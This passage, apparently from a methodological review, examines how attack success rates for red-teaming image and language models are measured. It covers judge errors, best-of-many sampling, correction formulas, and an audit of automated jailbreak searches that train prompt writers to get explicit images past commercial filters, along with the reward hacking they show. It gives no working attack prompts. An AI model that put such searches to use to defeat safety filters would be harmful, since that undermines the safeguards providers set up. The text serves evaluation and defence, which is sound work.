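| MMA | After erasure | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| P4D | Original | 58.68% | 20.66% |
| P4D | After erasure | 13.22% | 0.83% |

Both judges detected less nudity after erasure in every set, but the size of the drop differed. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate fell by a third according to NudeNet and by about two thirds according to LlavaGuard. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's sharper, more realistic skin may trigger the detector more often than the output of older models did.

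In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with another erasure method. In one attack on their modified model, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, while their own judging rule flagged none. NudeNet's false alarms included male torsos, covered people, blurred areas that looked censored, armour, puppets and abstract textures that resembled bodies.

Their rule counts an image only if explicit anatomy is visibly recognisable. It uses LlavaGuard's answers to two questions, one about anatomy and one about the composition as a whole, and both answers must be sufficiently positive. Either the anatomy answer must also be especially strong, or NudeNet's confidence must be at least 70%.

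### Stricter or more correct?

A judge that flags fewer images may be making fewer mistakes, or it may have a higher threshold for harm. NudeNet was wrong to flag armour, which isn't nudity under any sensible policy. But whether a man's bare chest counts depends on the policy. Xiang and colleagues exclude it by definition, while a provider with stricter rules could reasonably include it.

The clothed people in the FLUX images show that NudeNet's rates were too high. They don't show that LlavaGuard's rates were right, because nobody labelled the images and its misses are unknown. On the original model's MMA images, the two rates differ by 56.4 percentage points, so the tools disagreed on at least that share of the images. NudeNet may be wrong in most of those cases, but the true rate could still be well above LlavaGuard's 11.5%.

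Xiang and colleagues checked their rule against human labels on 83 images. It flagged 15 of the 19 images that showed explicit anatomy and none of the other 64. The perfect precision is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 83 images. They deliberately favoured precision over recall.

Those misses are too few to explain the gap with NudeNet. If the rule misses 4 in 19 harmful images and its errors are independent, the chance that it would miss $k$ harmful cases in a row is

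$$\left(\tfrac{4}{19}\right)^k.$$

This is about 4% for two cases and about 0.04% for five. So probably few of NudeNet's 36 cases showed explicit anatomy, if the rule works as well on these images as on the labelled ones. In this experiment, the second judge is stricter and more accurate.

The switch also happened to help the researchers' own method, VisualErase. Under NudeNet, this attack succeeded less often against three rival methods (13.4%, 23.2% and 25.4%) than against VisualErase (30.5%). Xiang and colleagues hid the source of each image from the judge and used the same thresholds for every method, which reduces the risk of bias. They also published the NudeNet results, so readers can see how much the scores depend on the judge.

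A tester can settle a disagreement between two judges without labelling every image. The images fall into four groups: flagged by both judges, only by the first, only by the second, or by neither. People can label a random sample from each group, and the tester can weight the results by group size. Checking only the flagged images would reveal the false alarms but none of the harmful images that both judges missed.

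### Replacing vague rules with conditions

Some disagreements come from the rule rather than the judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, proposed breaking vague rules into conditions that a vision-language model can check one at a time. A language model rates each rule for objectivity and rewrites it until it scores at least 9 out of 10. For example, a rule against people in swimwear or underwear spreading their legs "in a suggestive way" became a rule against spreading them more than 90 degrees apart.

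The system, called CLUE, first uses CLIP to discard rules that are clearly irrelevant to the image. It then splits each remaining rule into simpler conditions. A rule against fatal injuries becomes three conditions: a person or animal is visible, the body has bloody injuries, and the injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. The image breaks the rule only if all three hold.

For each condition $c$ and image $x$, CLUE calculates a score from the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no":

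$$s(x,c)=\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x,c)}{P(\text{yes}\mid x,c)+P(\text{no}\mid x,c)}.$$

CLUE compares a model's score for a statement with and without the image, because a high score may reflect what is common in photographs rather than what this image shows. Birthday candles in photographs are usually lit, so a model might give "the candles are lit" a score of 0.70 without the image. If the score with the image is 0.72, the image has barely changed it.

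It makes a similar comparison after removing the main object from the picture. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly reported that an animal's throat had been slit, apparently because of blood on the ground and on the animal's legs. If the score stays high after the animal is removed, the model is basing its answer on the background. When these quick checks are inconclusive, the model reasons through the condition in writing.

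The researchers tested CLUE on about 700 images that broke one of 14 rules and 700 that came close to breaking one. With the largest model, InternVL2-76B, it classified 94.8% of the images correctly and caught 95.9% of the violations. The same model classified 85.5% correctly when it received all the rules at once, and 71.8% when it had to decide whether an image was suitable for public viewing. With a smaller model, removing the checks for expectations and background cut accuracy from 87.4% to 66.6%.

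Rewriting the rule about legs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 98.0%. That gain probably overstates the benefit of the new wording, because the researchers generated a separate set of 100 test images for each version of the rule. Images made to show a precise angle may be easier to judge.

Wang and colleagues also report that Q16, LlavaGuard and other trained classifiers were only about 60% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. The comparison favours CLUE because the test images were based on CLUE's own rules, and the other classifiers had learned different definitions. CLUE's rules forbid any picture of a person taking a shower, for example. The results still show that a tester can't assume a trained classifier will follow a new policy.

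Precise conditions can also forbid harmless images. The rule about showers would forbid an ordinary soap advertisement, and the 90-degree rule would forbid a photo of a diver doing the splits in mid-air.

### When the judge refuses to answer

General vision-language models sometimes refuse to score an image, usually because of their safety training. Whenever GPT-4o refused, Choi and Yoon recorded the image as unsafe with a probability of 1. Qu and colleagues also counted refusals as unsafe.

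Suppose the bakery's judge receives 70 pictures, flags 20 and refuses to score 10. The tester could report any of three rates:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as forbidden | 30 / 70 | 42.9% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 60 | 33.3% |
| Count them as permitted | 20 / 70 | 28.6% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates always equals the share of images the judge refused, which here is 14.3 percentage points. Choi and Yoon don't say how many images GPT-4o refused, so readers can't work out how much the refusals affected their results.

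Counting refusals as unsafe makes some sense, because a judge is more likely to refuse an explicit picture than one of an everyday object. But it can exaggerate the benefit of a safety method, even though it can only raise the reported rates of harm. If the judge refuses many harmless but revealing pictures from the original model and few from the safer one, the original model's rate rises more and the improvement looks larger than it is.

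The best solution is to report refusals separately and have people label the refused images. There will often be few enough images for this to be practical, and the labels would show whether a refusal from that judge reliably indicates harm.

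## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are as misleading as a comparison of survival rates measured over different periods. In an example similar to theirs, 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% survive on the old one, but the researchers followed the new drug's patients for two years and the others for three. The higher survival rate therefore doesn't show that the new drug is better.

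In their account, a success rate estimates an underlying quantity, as the survival rate in a trial estimates the rate for future patients. Three things define that quantity: the success criterion, the distribution of goals (the range of forbidden requests that the test prompts represent), and the conditions of the test, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries count. A comparison is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the measurements are valid, so that each rate comes close to the quantity it estimates. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't make the quantities comparable or the measurements valid.

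All of the cases involve language models that answer in text. The reasoning doesn't depend on the type of output, so it also applies to images, but the effects may be larger or smaller for images.

### Different tests with the same name

Two testers could both report an "attack success rate" for the bakery's image service. The first counts any flame as a violation, uses ordinary birthday orders, and generates one picture per request. The second counts only lit candles, uses requests that staff wrote to make the model fail, and generates twenty pictures per request.

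Changing the classifier that judges the images can change what counts as a success. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) compared several ways of having a language model write test prompts for image models. One method had the highest success rate according to NudeNet (51%), but the lowest according to Q16 (12%) and Stable Diffusion's safety filter (2%). The three classifiers detect different things, so none of these rates can show which method is the most effective overall.

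Success rates for different types of harm are hard to compare because the prompts for one type may be more difficult than those for another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. OpenAI's system produced a safe image far less often for sexual prompts than for political ones, but this may partly reflect how difficult the staff made each set. The comparison would mean more if both sets came from real users' requests, because the rates would then describe how the system performs in use.

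Testing conditions also vary widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-teaming results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they run.

### One try or many

If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each answer independently has a probability $p=0.01$ of counting as a success, the chance of at least one success in $K=392$ answers is $1-(1-p)^K$, or about 0.98. The value of $K$ comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first attack could choose from 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one. The first attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

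The researchers also sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but an attack that gets many tries should have to beat simply repeating the request.

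Image models have the same problem, because each run starts from different noise. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* generates ten images per prompt and reports both the rate for images and the rate for prompts. The choice between them can even decide whether a defence seems to work:

| FLUX.1 Dev | Images flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged image |
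|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| SAeUron | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| Erasing | 23.1% | 58.5% |
| EraseDiff | 23.7% | 53.8% |

SAeUron and Erasing make the model look safer by the first count and less safe by the second. With SAeUron, more prompts produced at least one flagged image, but those prompts averaged fewer flagged images each (about 3.7 out of ten, down from 4.6).

The formula for repeated tries also needs care, because prompts differ. If every prompt had a 24.7% chance of a flagged image on each try, about 94% of prompts would have at least one in ten tries, instead of 54%. The flagged images are concentrated on some of the prompts. For $M$ prompts with separate chances $p_i$, the expected rate is

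$$1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_i)^K.$$

Two models with the same one-try success rate can have very different rates over many tries. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of drawing a lit candle on each try, whatever the request, while another always draws one for a tenth of requests and never for the rest. Both have a one-try rate of 10%. With ten tries per request, the first draws a candle at least once for about 65% of requests, and the second still does so for 10%.

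Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, saw rankings change in this way. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower one-try rate than another but overtook it by 15 tries. They describe the spread of chances across prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. For a large number of tries, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is then roughly

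$$C\,K^{-a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the spread. A small $a$ means that many prompts have almost no chance of success, so the rate climbs slowly. Using 100 tries per prompt, the researchers predicted the success rate over 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by about 12.

These predictions are about what the judge will flag, and its false positives accumulate just as real successes do, as in the bakery search that reported 64% against a model that never broke the rule. When some outputs really are harmful, the chance of at least one flag is

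$$1-\bigl(1-[\text{TPR}\,p+\text{FPR}\,(1-p)]\bigr)^K,$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in text models by having people check thousands of answers that a judge had flagged. In one comparison, an attack that makes a very large number of tries had the highest reported success rate. When the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, that attack came last. This adjustment removes false alarms but ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can only lower a rate. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

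The right number of tries depends on whether the question is about a determined attacker, who can try hundreds of times, or a parent ordering a birthday picture, who may try once. Testers who keep the verdict on every image can later calculate the success rate for one try or for many. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't define their success rate clearly and leave the calculation out of their published code.

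### Test prompts that ask for nothing forbidden

A success rate also means little if the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts mentioned above, which Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without an attack, models "failed" on 31% to 52% of them, and on more than 80% in some categories.

Some of these prompts were ordinary questions, such as a question about tips for using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, the researchers compared all ten prompts with the OpenAI policy that probably applied then. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline, and two clearly broke no rule. Many were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, rather than requests to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category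 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

Ten prompts are a small sample, and another reader might classify some borderline ones differently. But even on a generous reading, too few are clear violations to support that conclusion.

Harmless prompts can raise the success rate in text tests but lower it in image tests. Judges of text often check whether the model complied with the request, so a helpful answer to a harmless question counts as a success. A detector such as NudeNet scores only the image, and harmless prompts mostly produce harmless images. If the bakery's tester adds 100 requests for fruit tarts to the 100 requests for lit candles, the success rate falls from 28% to 14%, although the model hasn't changed.

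### How a judge can create a difference

Now suppose that two tests use the same good prompts and allow one try each. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the harmful outputs, which make up $\alpha$ of the total, and a share FPR of the harmless ones, which make up $1-\alpha$. The expected reported rate is therefore

$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

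Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally unsafe. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 percentage points worse only because the judge flags its outputs more readily. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal the problem.

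The choice of judge can change how two models compare. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. For images, OpenAI's moderation service flagged Juggernaut-XL's gore more than twice as often as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's, although people found the two models' images about equally violent.

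The attack method matters too, since some attacks produce strange outputs that confuse a judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the accuracy of four judges depended on the combination of model and attack. On answers to unmodified harmful requests, one judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model. These figures are lower than a tester would see across all answers, because people labelled only the answers another judge had already flagged. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

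### Correcting a reported rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate from the reported rate $r$:

$$\hat{\alpha}=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from measurements that contain errors.

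The bakery's judge flagged 35 of 70 pictures, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 33.3%. The corrected rate is $(0.50-0.333)/(0.75-0.333)=0.40$, which matches the 28 of the 70 pictures that really showed lit candles. The formula also gives a corrected rate of 50% for both systems in the table if the tester uses each system's own error rates.

If the tester applies System B's error rates to System A, A's estimate becomes $(0.46-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)\approx0.27$. The correction widens the false difference between the two systems from 14 points to 23.

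The formula assumes that the judge does better than guessing (TPR greater than FPR), as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states, and that its error rates on the human-labelled sample also hold in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of harmful cases may differ between the sample and the test, as long as the judge treats each kind of case the same way in both. Testers can therefore collect extra harmful examples for the sample. But if those examples are mostly blatant and the test contains many mild cases, the sample will overstate the judge's recall.

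The error rates must also be for the same unit as the success rate, whether images or prompts. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless images will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless prompts when each prompt has ten images and one flagged image is enough to count it. Correcting a rate for prompts with error rates for images therefore gives the wrong answer. A single agreement figure, such as the 89.2% that Leng and colleagues report for OpenAI's service, can't be used in the formula.

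The correction becomes unstable when TPR is close to FPR, because the formula divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimate by 1.7 points if the difference is 0.6, and by 10 points if it is 0.1. The three moderation tools that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on stereotypes, so the reported rate for stereotypes contains almost no information about the true rate.

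*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such comparisons can be badly wrong. Mistral Large judged biology answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
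| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The true positive rate and false positive rate differed by only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Sharing error rates gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Using separate rates avoided the false confidence but produced an interval too wide to be useful.

PPI++ starts with the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to reduce random error. It found the right winner but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate for each model, and how much that difference varies between models. These checks can warn of a problem, but good results on them don't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions the results looked fairly good, yet the shared correction still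 produced a clear winner between two models that were almost exactly tied.

### How many images people need to label

A corrected rate is uncertain because the tester estimates both the reported rate and the judge's error rates from samples. For $n$ images that only the judge scores, plus $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless images that people have labelled, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+\dfrac{\hat{\alpha}^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+\dfrac{(1-\hat{\alpha})^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

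With 1,000 scored images and 100 human-labelled images of each kind, System B's attack success rate has a 95% interval of about 50% ± 10 percentage points. Scoring a million images would narrow it only to ± 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample. With the same numbers for System A, the interval for the difference between the two systems is about ± 15 points, even after people have labelled 400 images in total.

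In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge with the same error rates needs only about 200 labels for an interval less than ten points wide. The reported rate in that example is 30%, the same as the false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero. Their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which makes it much shorter.

A tester might do better to ignore the judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen images from System B and the tester counts the harmful ones, the interval is about ± 7 points, narrower than with the judge's help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' condition implies that, when the true rate is 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases must be at least 85% accurate before the correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of chatbot comparisons met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another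 set.

Testers can also choose which images to label. When nearly every image is harmless, the false positive term dominates the formula and a small error in the false positive rate matters a lot, so they should label more harmless images than harmful ones.

The formula treats all images as independent, but ten images from one prompt tend to resemble each other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard adjustment that divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of outputs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With ten images per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 images provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. In the more extreme case of a search that learns from each attempt, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial, however many prompts it tries, and says a tester must restart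 it from scratch to get a second.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this kind of dependence well. The researchers used 164 human-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. To calculate the interval, they repeatedly resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs, and also varied the judge's error rates. Someone testing an image model could resample whole prompts in the same way.

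### Showing that a failure exists

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a red team may not be trying to measure a rate. They note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" by producing examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. Their criticism applies only when someone treats the results as measurements and compares them.

This is a good defence of a lot of useful work. When Mindgard obtained graphic images from ChatGPT, OpenAI could add protections without knowing how often the prompt worked. An existence proof also relies much less on an automatic judge, because a person can look at the one image that matters. The criterion still matters, because a picture of an unlit candle doesn't show that the model can produce a lit one.

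But an existence proof can't rank two systems if both fail at least once. A single failure can even be evidence of a lower rate. By Kaur's formula, a tester who runs 520 prompts is about seven times as likely to see exactly one failure if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, because the expected number of failures is between two and three at the lower rate and about five at the higher one. That one failure still proves that the model can produce the harmful output, however many other results are harmless.

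A measured rate of zero is harder to interpret. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.57%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the judge catches every harmful image. If it catches only 30.4% of them, as OpenAI's moderation service did for sexual content, the limit rises to about 1.9%. The correction formula can't adjust a rate of zero, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a zero result sets no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

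When a search finds nothing, the tester also needs to know whether it would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur gives the example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the search still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by running the search on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur found that developers almost never report the result.

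## What happens when the search is steered by the score that reports its success?

A picture can get a high score because it is harmful or because the judge scores it wrongly, and a search keeps both kinds. When a system's safeguards make harmful pictures very rare, most of the high scores may be mistakes.

On a fixed set of outputs, a judge's mistakes can partly cancel out. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight automatic judges marked the same 1,040 chatbot answers from an attack that doesn't use a judge. The attack success rates they gave ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while people found 48 successes, or 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation service missed 35 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 45 other answers. Its attack success rate would therefore be 5.6%, close to the true rate even though most of its flags were wrong.

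A search upsets this balance, because it follows up false alarms and abandons harmful pictures that the judge misses.

Suppose the bakery's judge flags 90% of lit candles and 1% of other pictures, mainly cakes with glossy marmalade. The image service has good safeguards, so 1,000 requests produce only two lit candles. The judge flags both, along with ten marmalade cakes. The prompt writer then writes 50 new requests in the style of each flagged picture. Of the 500 marmalade requests, 400 produce a cake that the judge flags. Of the 100 candle requests, the safeguards let ten through, and the judge flags nine.

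| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 600 |
| Lit candles | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 400 |
| Reported success rate | 1.2% | 68.2% |
| True success rate | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The judge would label any given picture the same way in both rounds, but its false positive rate has risen from 1% to 68% because the search has filled the second round with pictures that the judge mislabels. Applying the correction formula for judge errors with the first round's error rates makes the estimate less accurate, raising it from the reported 68.2% to about 75%.

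Researchers call this reward hacking, after the "reward", the score that a system learns to increase.

### Evidence that selection collects mistakes

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports the clearest image experiment, which tested whether images matched their prompts, not whether they were harmful. A prompt might ask, for example, for one object to the left of another. For each of 398 prompts, a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The experiment compared that image with a single image from a version of the same model trained further with an automatic score as its reward. People, a second vision-language model and an object-detection program judged both images.

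| Who judged | Picked images that were correct | Trained model's images that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The vision-language judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from each source. It also passed 34.7% of the wrong images picked by the other vision-language model, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The other vision-language model had picked each image from a set of 16, so the wrong ones it picked tended to have errors that such models miss.

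The object detector, which works much like the score used in training, erred in the other direction. It passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picked images. Each method did better relative to the other when the images were evaluated by a score similar to the one that had guided it.

Selection may not explain the whole gap between 34.7% and 18.8%, because the two sets of images also came from different versions of the model. A cleaner comparison would use unselected images from the original version.

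*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a closer comparison, though it studies text rather than images. Two of its attacks are closely related, but only one uses a judge's feedback to improve its prompts. On one language model, a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless answers a little better than chance for the attack without feedback (an AUC of 0.64) and no better than chance for the attack with feedback (0.48).

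### When a second judge helps

Scoring the results with a different judge from the one that steers the search removes only the mistakes the two judges don't share. If the second judge also labels marmalade as flame, it will count most of the 400 false alarms as harmful too.

The same problem limits panels of judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ judges whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average score has the variance

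$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Adding judges reduces the effect of their independent errors but not of the errors they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce error only as much as about 1.8 independent judges would, and no number of judges can do better than two independent ones.

Longer searches also find larger errors. Suppose the search keeps the best-scoring of $K$ candidates, the judges have no constant bias, and extreme errors are rare. On average, the winner's score then overstates its true quality by at most

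$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ describes the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises this limit by about 41%.

Comparing the scores of several automated judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If they all overrate the harm in the same kind of image, their scores look just as they would if those images really were that harmful. The tester therefore needs an outside check, such as human labels.

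Shared errors seem to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer, so a second accurate judge may miss many of the first one's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that every other judge got wrong. Bhatnagar tried two more vision-language judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, and both were too lenient with the wrong picks in the same way.

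Combining scores has also had limited success in training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using several rewards only partly stops image models from producing visibly flawed pictures that score well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against one panel can expose the blind spots its members share.

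Still, a search can make real progress even when a flawed judge steers it. *ConceptMix++* (2025) revised prompts so that image models would draw more of the requested features. The gains were very similar whether GPT-4o both guided the revisions and scored the results, or another vision-language model guided the revisions. These gains may well be genuine, since real successes are easier to find when no safeguard blocks them. But both judges were vision-language models, so the experiment can't rule out errors they share.

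The safest choice is to measure success with a different kind of judge from the one that steers the search, and to have people label a sample of the final images from each method. Labeling images only from the start of the search isn't enough, because the reporting judge's error rates may have changed by the end.

### The RISE audit

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined how much this matters for published searches. They labelled about 1,300 generated images, counting only explicit violations as harmful and leaving out borderline cases. They then compared the judges from earlier papers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model that they gave strict written criteria. They had revised these criteria in trial runs after looking at false alarms, and they call the result a calibrated judge.

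These are the nudity results for commercial systems from OpenAI (DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2) and Google (the two Nano Banana models). Each cell in the last four columns gives precision, then recall.

| Image system | Explicit images | Gemini | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 67% / 70% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 8% | 27% / 57% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 51% / 73% | 19% / 88% | 60% / 12% | 16% / 81% |
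| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | 68% / 71% | 33% / 95% | 71% / 24% | 80% / 19% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 56% / 91% | 29% / 95% | 17% / 5% | 22% / 9% |

InternVL2 caught most of the explicit images, but it also flagged more than half of the non-explicit images on every system. It flagged nearly every GPT-Image-2 image, and a third of those it flagged were explicit, the same share as among all the GPT-Image-2 images. NudeNet missed at least three quarters of the explicit images on every system. Its precision figures mean little because each rests on only five to seven flagged images.

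The older judges did much better on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, where NudeNet had a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. This is probably because the stricter systems' filters already remove easily recognised nudity, leaving the kind that detectors tend to miss.

The researchers also ran three searches, each with its original judge or a close equivalent, and then had Gemini score the same outputs. The searches were Curiosity, an earlier method that trains a prompt writer; a reconstruction of Xu and colleagues' Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration; and RPG-RT, a 2025 method that trains a prompt writer for each target.

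| Search | Success by its own judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 100% | 0% |
| Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration (reconstruction) | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images in 990 calls (0.3%) |

The result for Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration is the easiest to interpret because both columns count prompts. For RPG-RT, the first figure is a share of prompts and the second is a share of calls to the image system, so the drop looks steeper than it was. Three images can come from at most three prompts, or 9% of the 33, which is still far below 52%.

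### What a better judge changed

Kharlapenko and colleagues next trained the prompt writers with Gemini's score as the reward. The share of images that Gemini counted as successes rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for the reconstruction, and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. This suggests that training on the original judges' scores had misdirected the searches.

But Gemini both steered the new runs and measured them, which is the arrangement that the audit criticises, so some of the gain may come from Gemini's mistakes. Gemini also steers RISE, the paper's own search. In one RISE run on DALL·E 3, Gemini counted 24.4% of the prompts as successes, while people confirmed 13.3%. If people confirmed a similar proportion of Curiosity's successes, its rate would be about 7% instead of 13%, which is still an improvement on zero.

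The better judge didn't help the searches get past stricter safeguards. Curiosity and the reconstruction had trained against an image model with a lenient output filter. When the researchers tightened the filter without changing the image model, neither had any successes by Gemini's scoring. Training against the strict filter from the start also failed, because there was too little to learn from. While gathering examples for the reconstruction, about 1,500 calls produced 51 successes with the lenient filter and only three with the strict one.

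RPG-RT still depended on its human-written starting prompts. With simpler ones, it had no successes at all.

### How far to trust the audit

Kharlapenko and colleagues have an interest in low scores for older searches, which make RISE look better. They labelled the images themselves and rescored the older searches with the judge that steers RISE. The labellers also had very little guidance, and their agreement on nudity was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57). Gemini was given detailed criteria, so some of its disagreements with the labellers may be due to a different definition.

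Gemini's precision was 51% to 68%, so about a third to a half of its flags were wrong. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't explain why the success rates fell after rescoring, because false alarms raise a success rate. Only missed violations could make the rescored rates too low. For the reconstruction's original success rate of 73.3% to be right, Gemini must have missed the harm in at least 50 of 55 successful prompts. Its recall would then be 9% or less, but its measured recall was at least 70%.

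The measured recall may be too high, however. The researchers chose images for the main nudity set partly by Gemini's score, taking extra images with high scores. Suppose Gemini gives 200 of 10,000 images a high score, and 100 of those are explicit. Another 100 explicit images are among the 9,800 with low scores, so the true recall is 50%. If people label 100 images from each group, they will find about 50 explicit images in the high-scoring group and one in the low-scoring group. Recall will then appear to be 98%, unless the researchers weight the groups by size. The rescored rates could therefore be somewhat too low, although an error large enough to make the 73.3% correct seems unlikely.

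Xu and colleagues describe their code and data as released, but Kharlapenko and colleagues report finding nothing usable, so they reconstructed the method from the paper's description. The original may perform better than this reconstruction. Their RPG-RT results are more reliable because they had its public code and measured a success rate of 75% in an older setting, close to the 77% in the original paper.

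Besides judge error, stronger safeguards are probably another reason that old success rates no longer hold. The researchers reproduced three other methods on the older models from the original papers, with success rates of 92% to 100%. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% even by their own judges, so there were no false successes for a better judge to correct.

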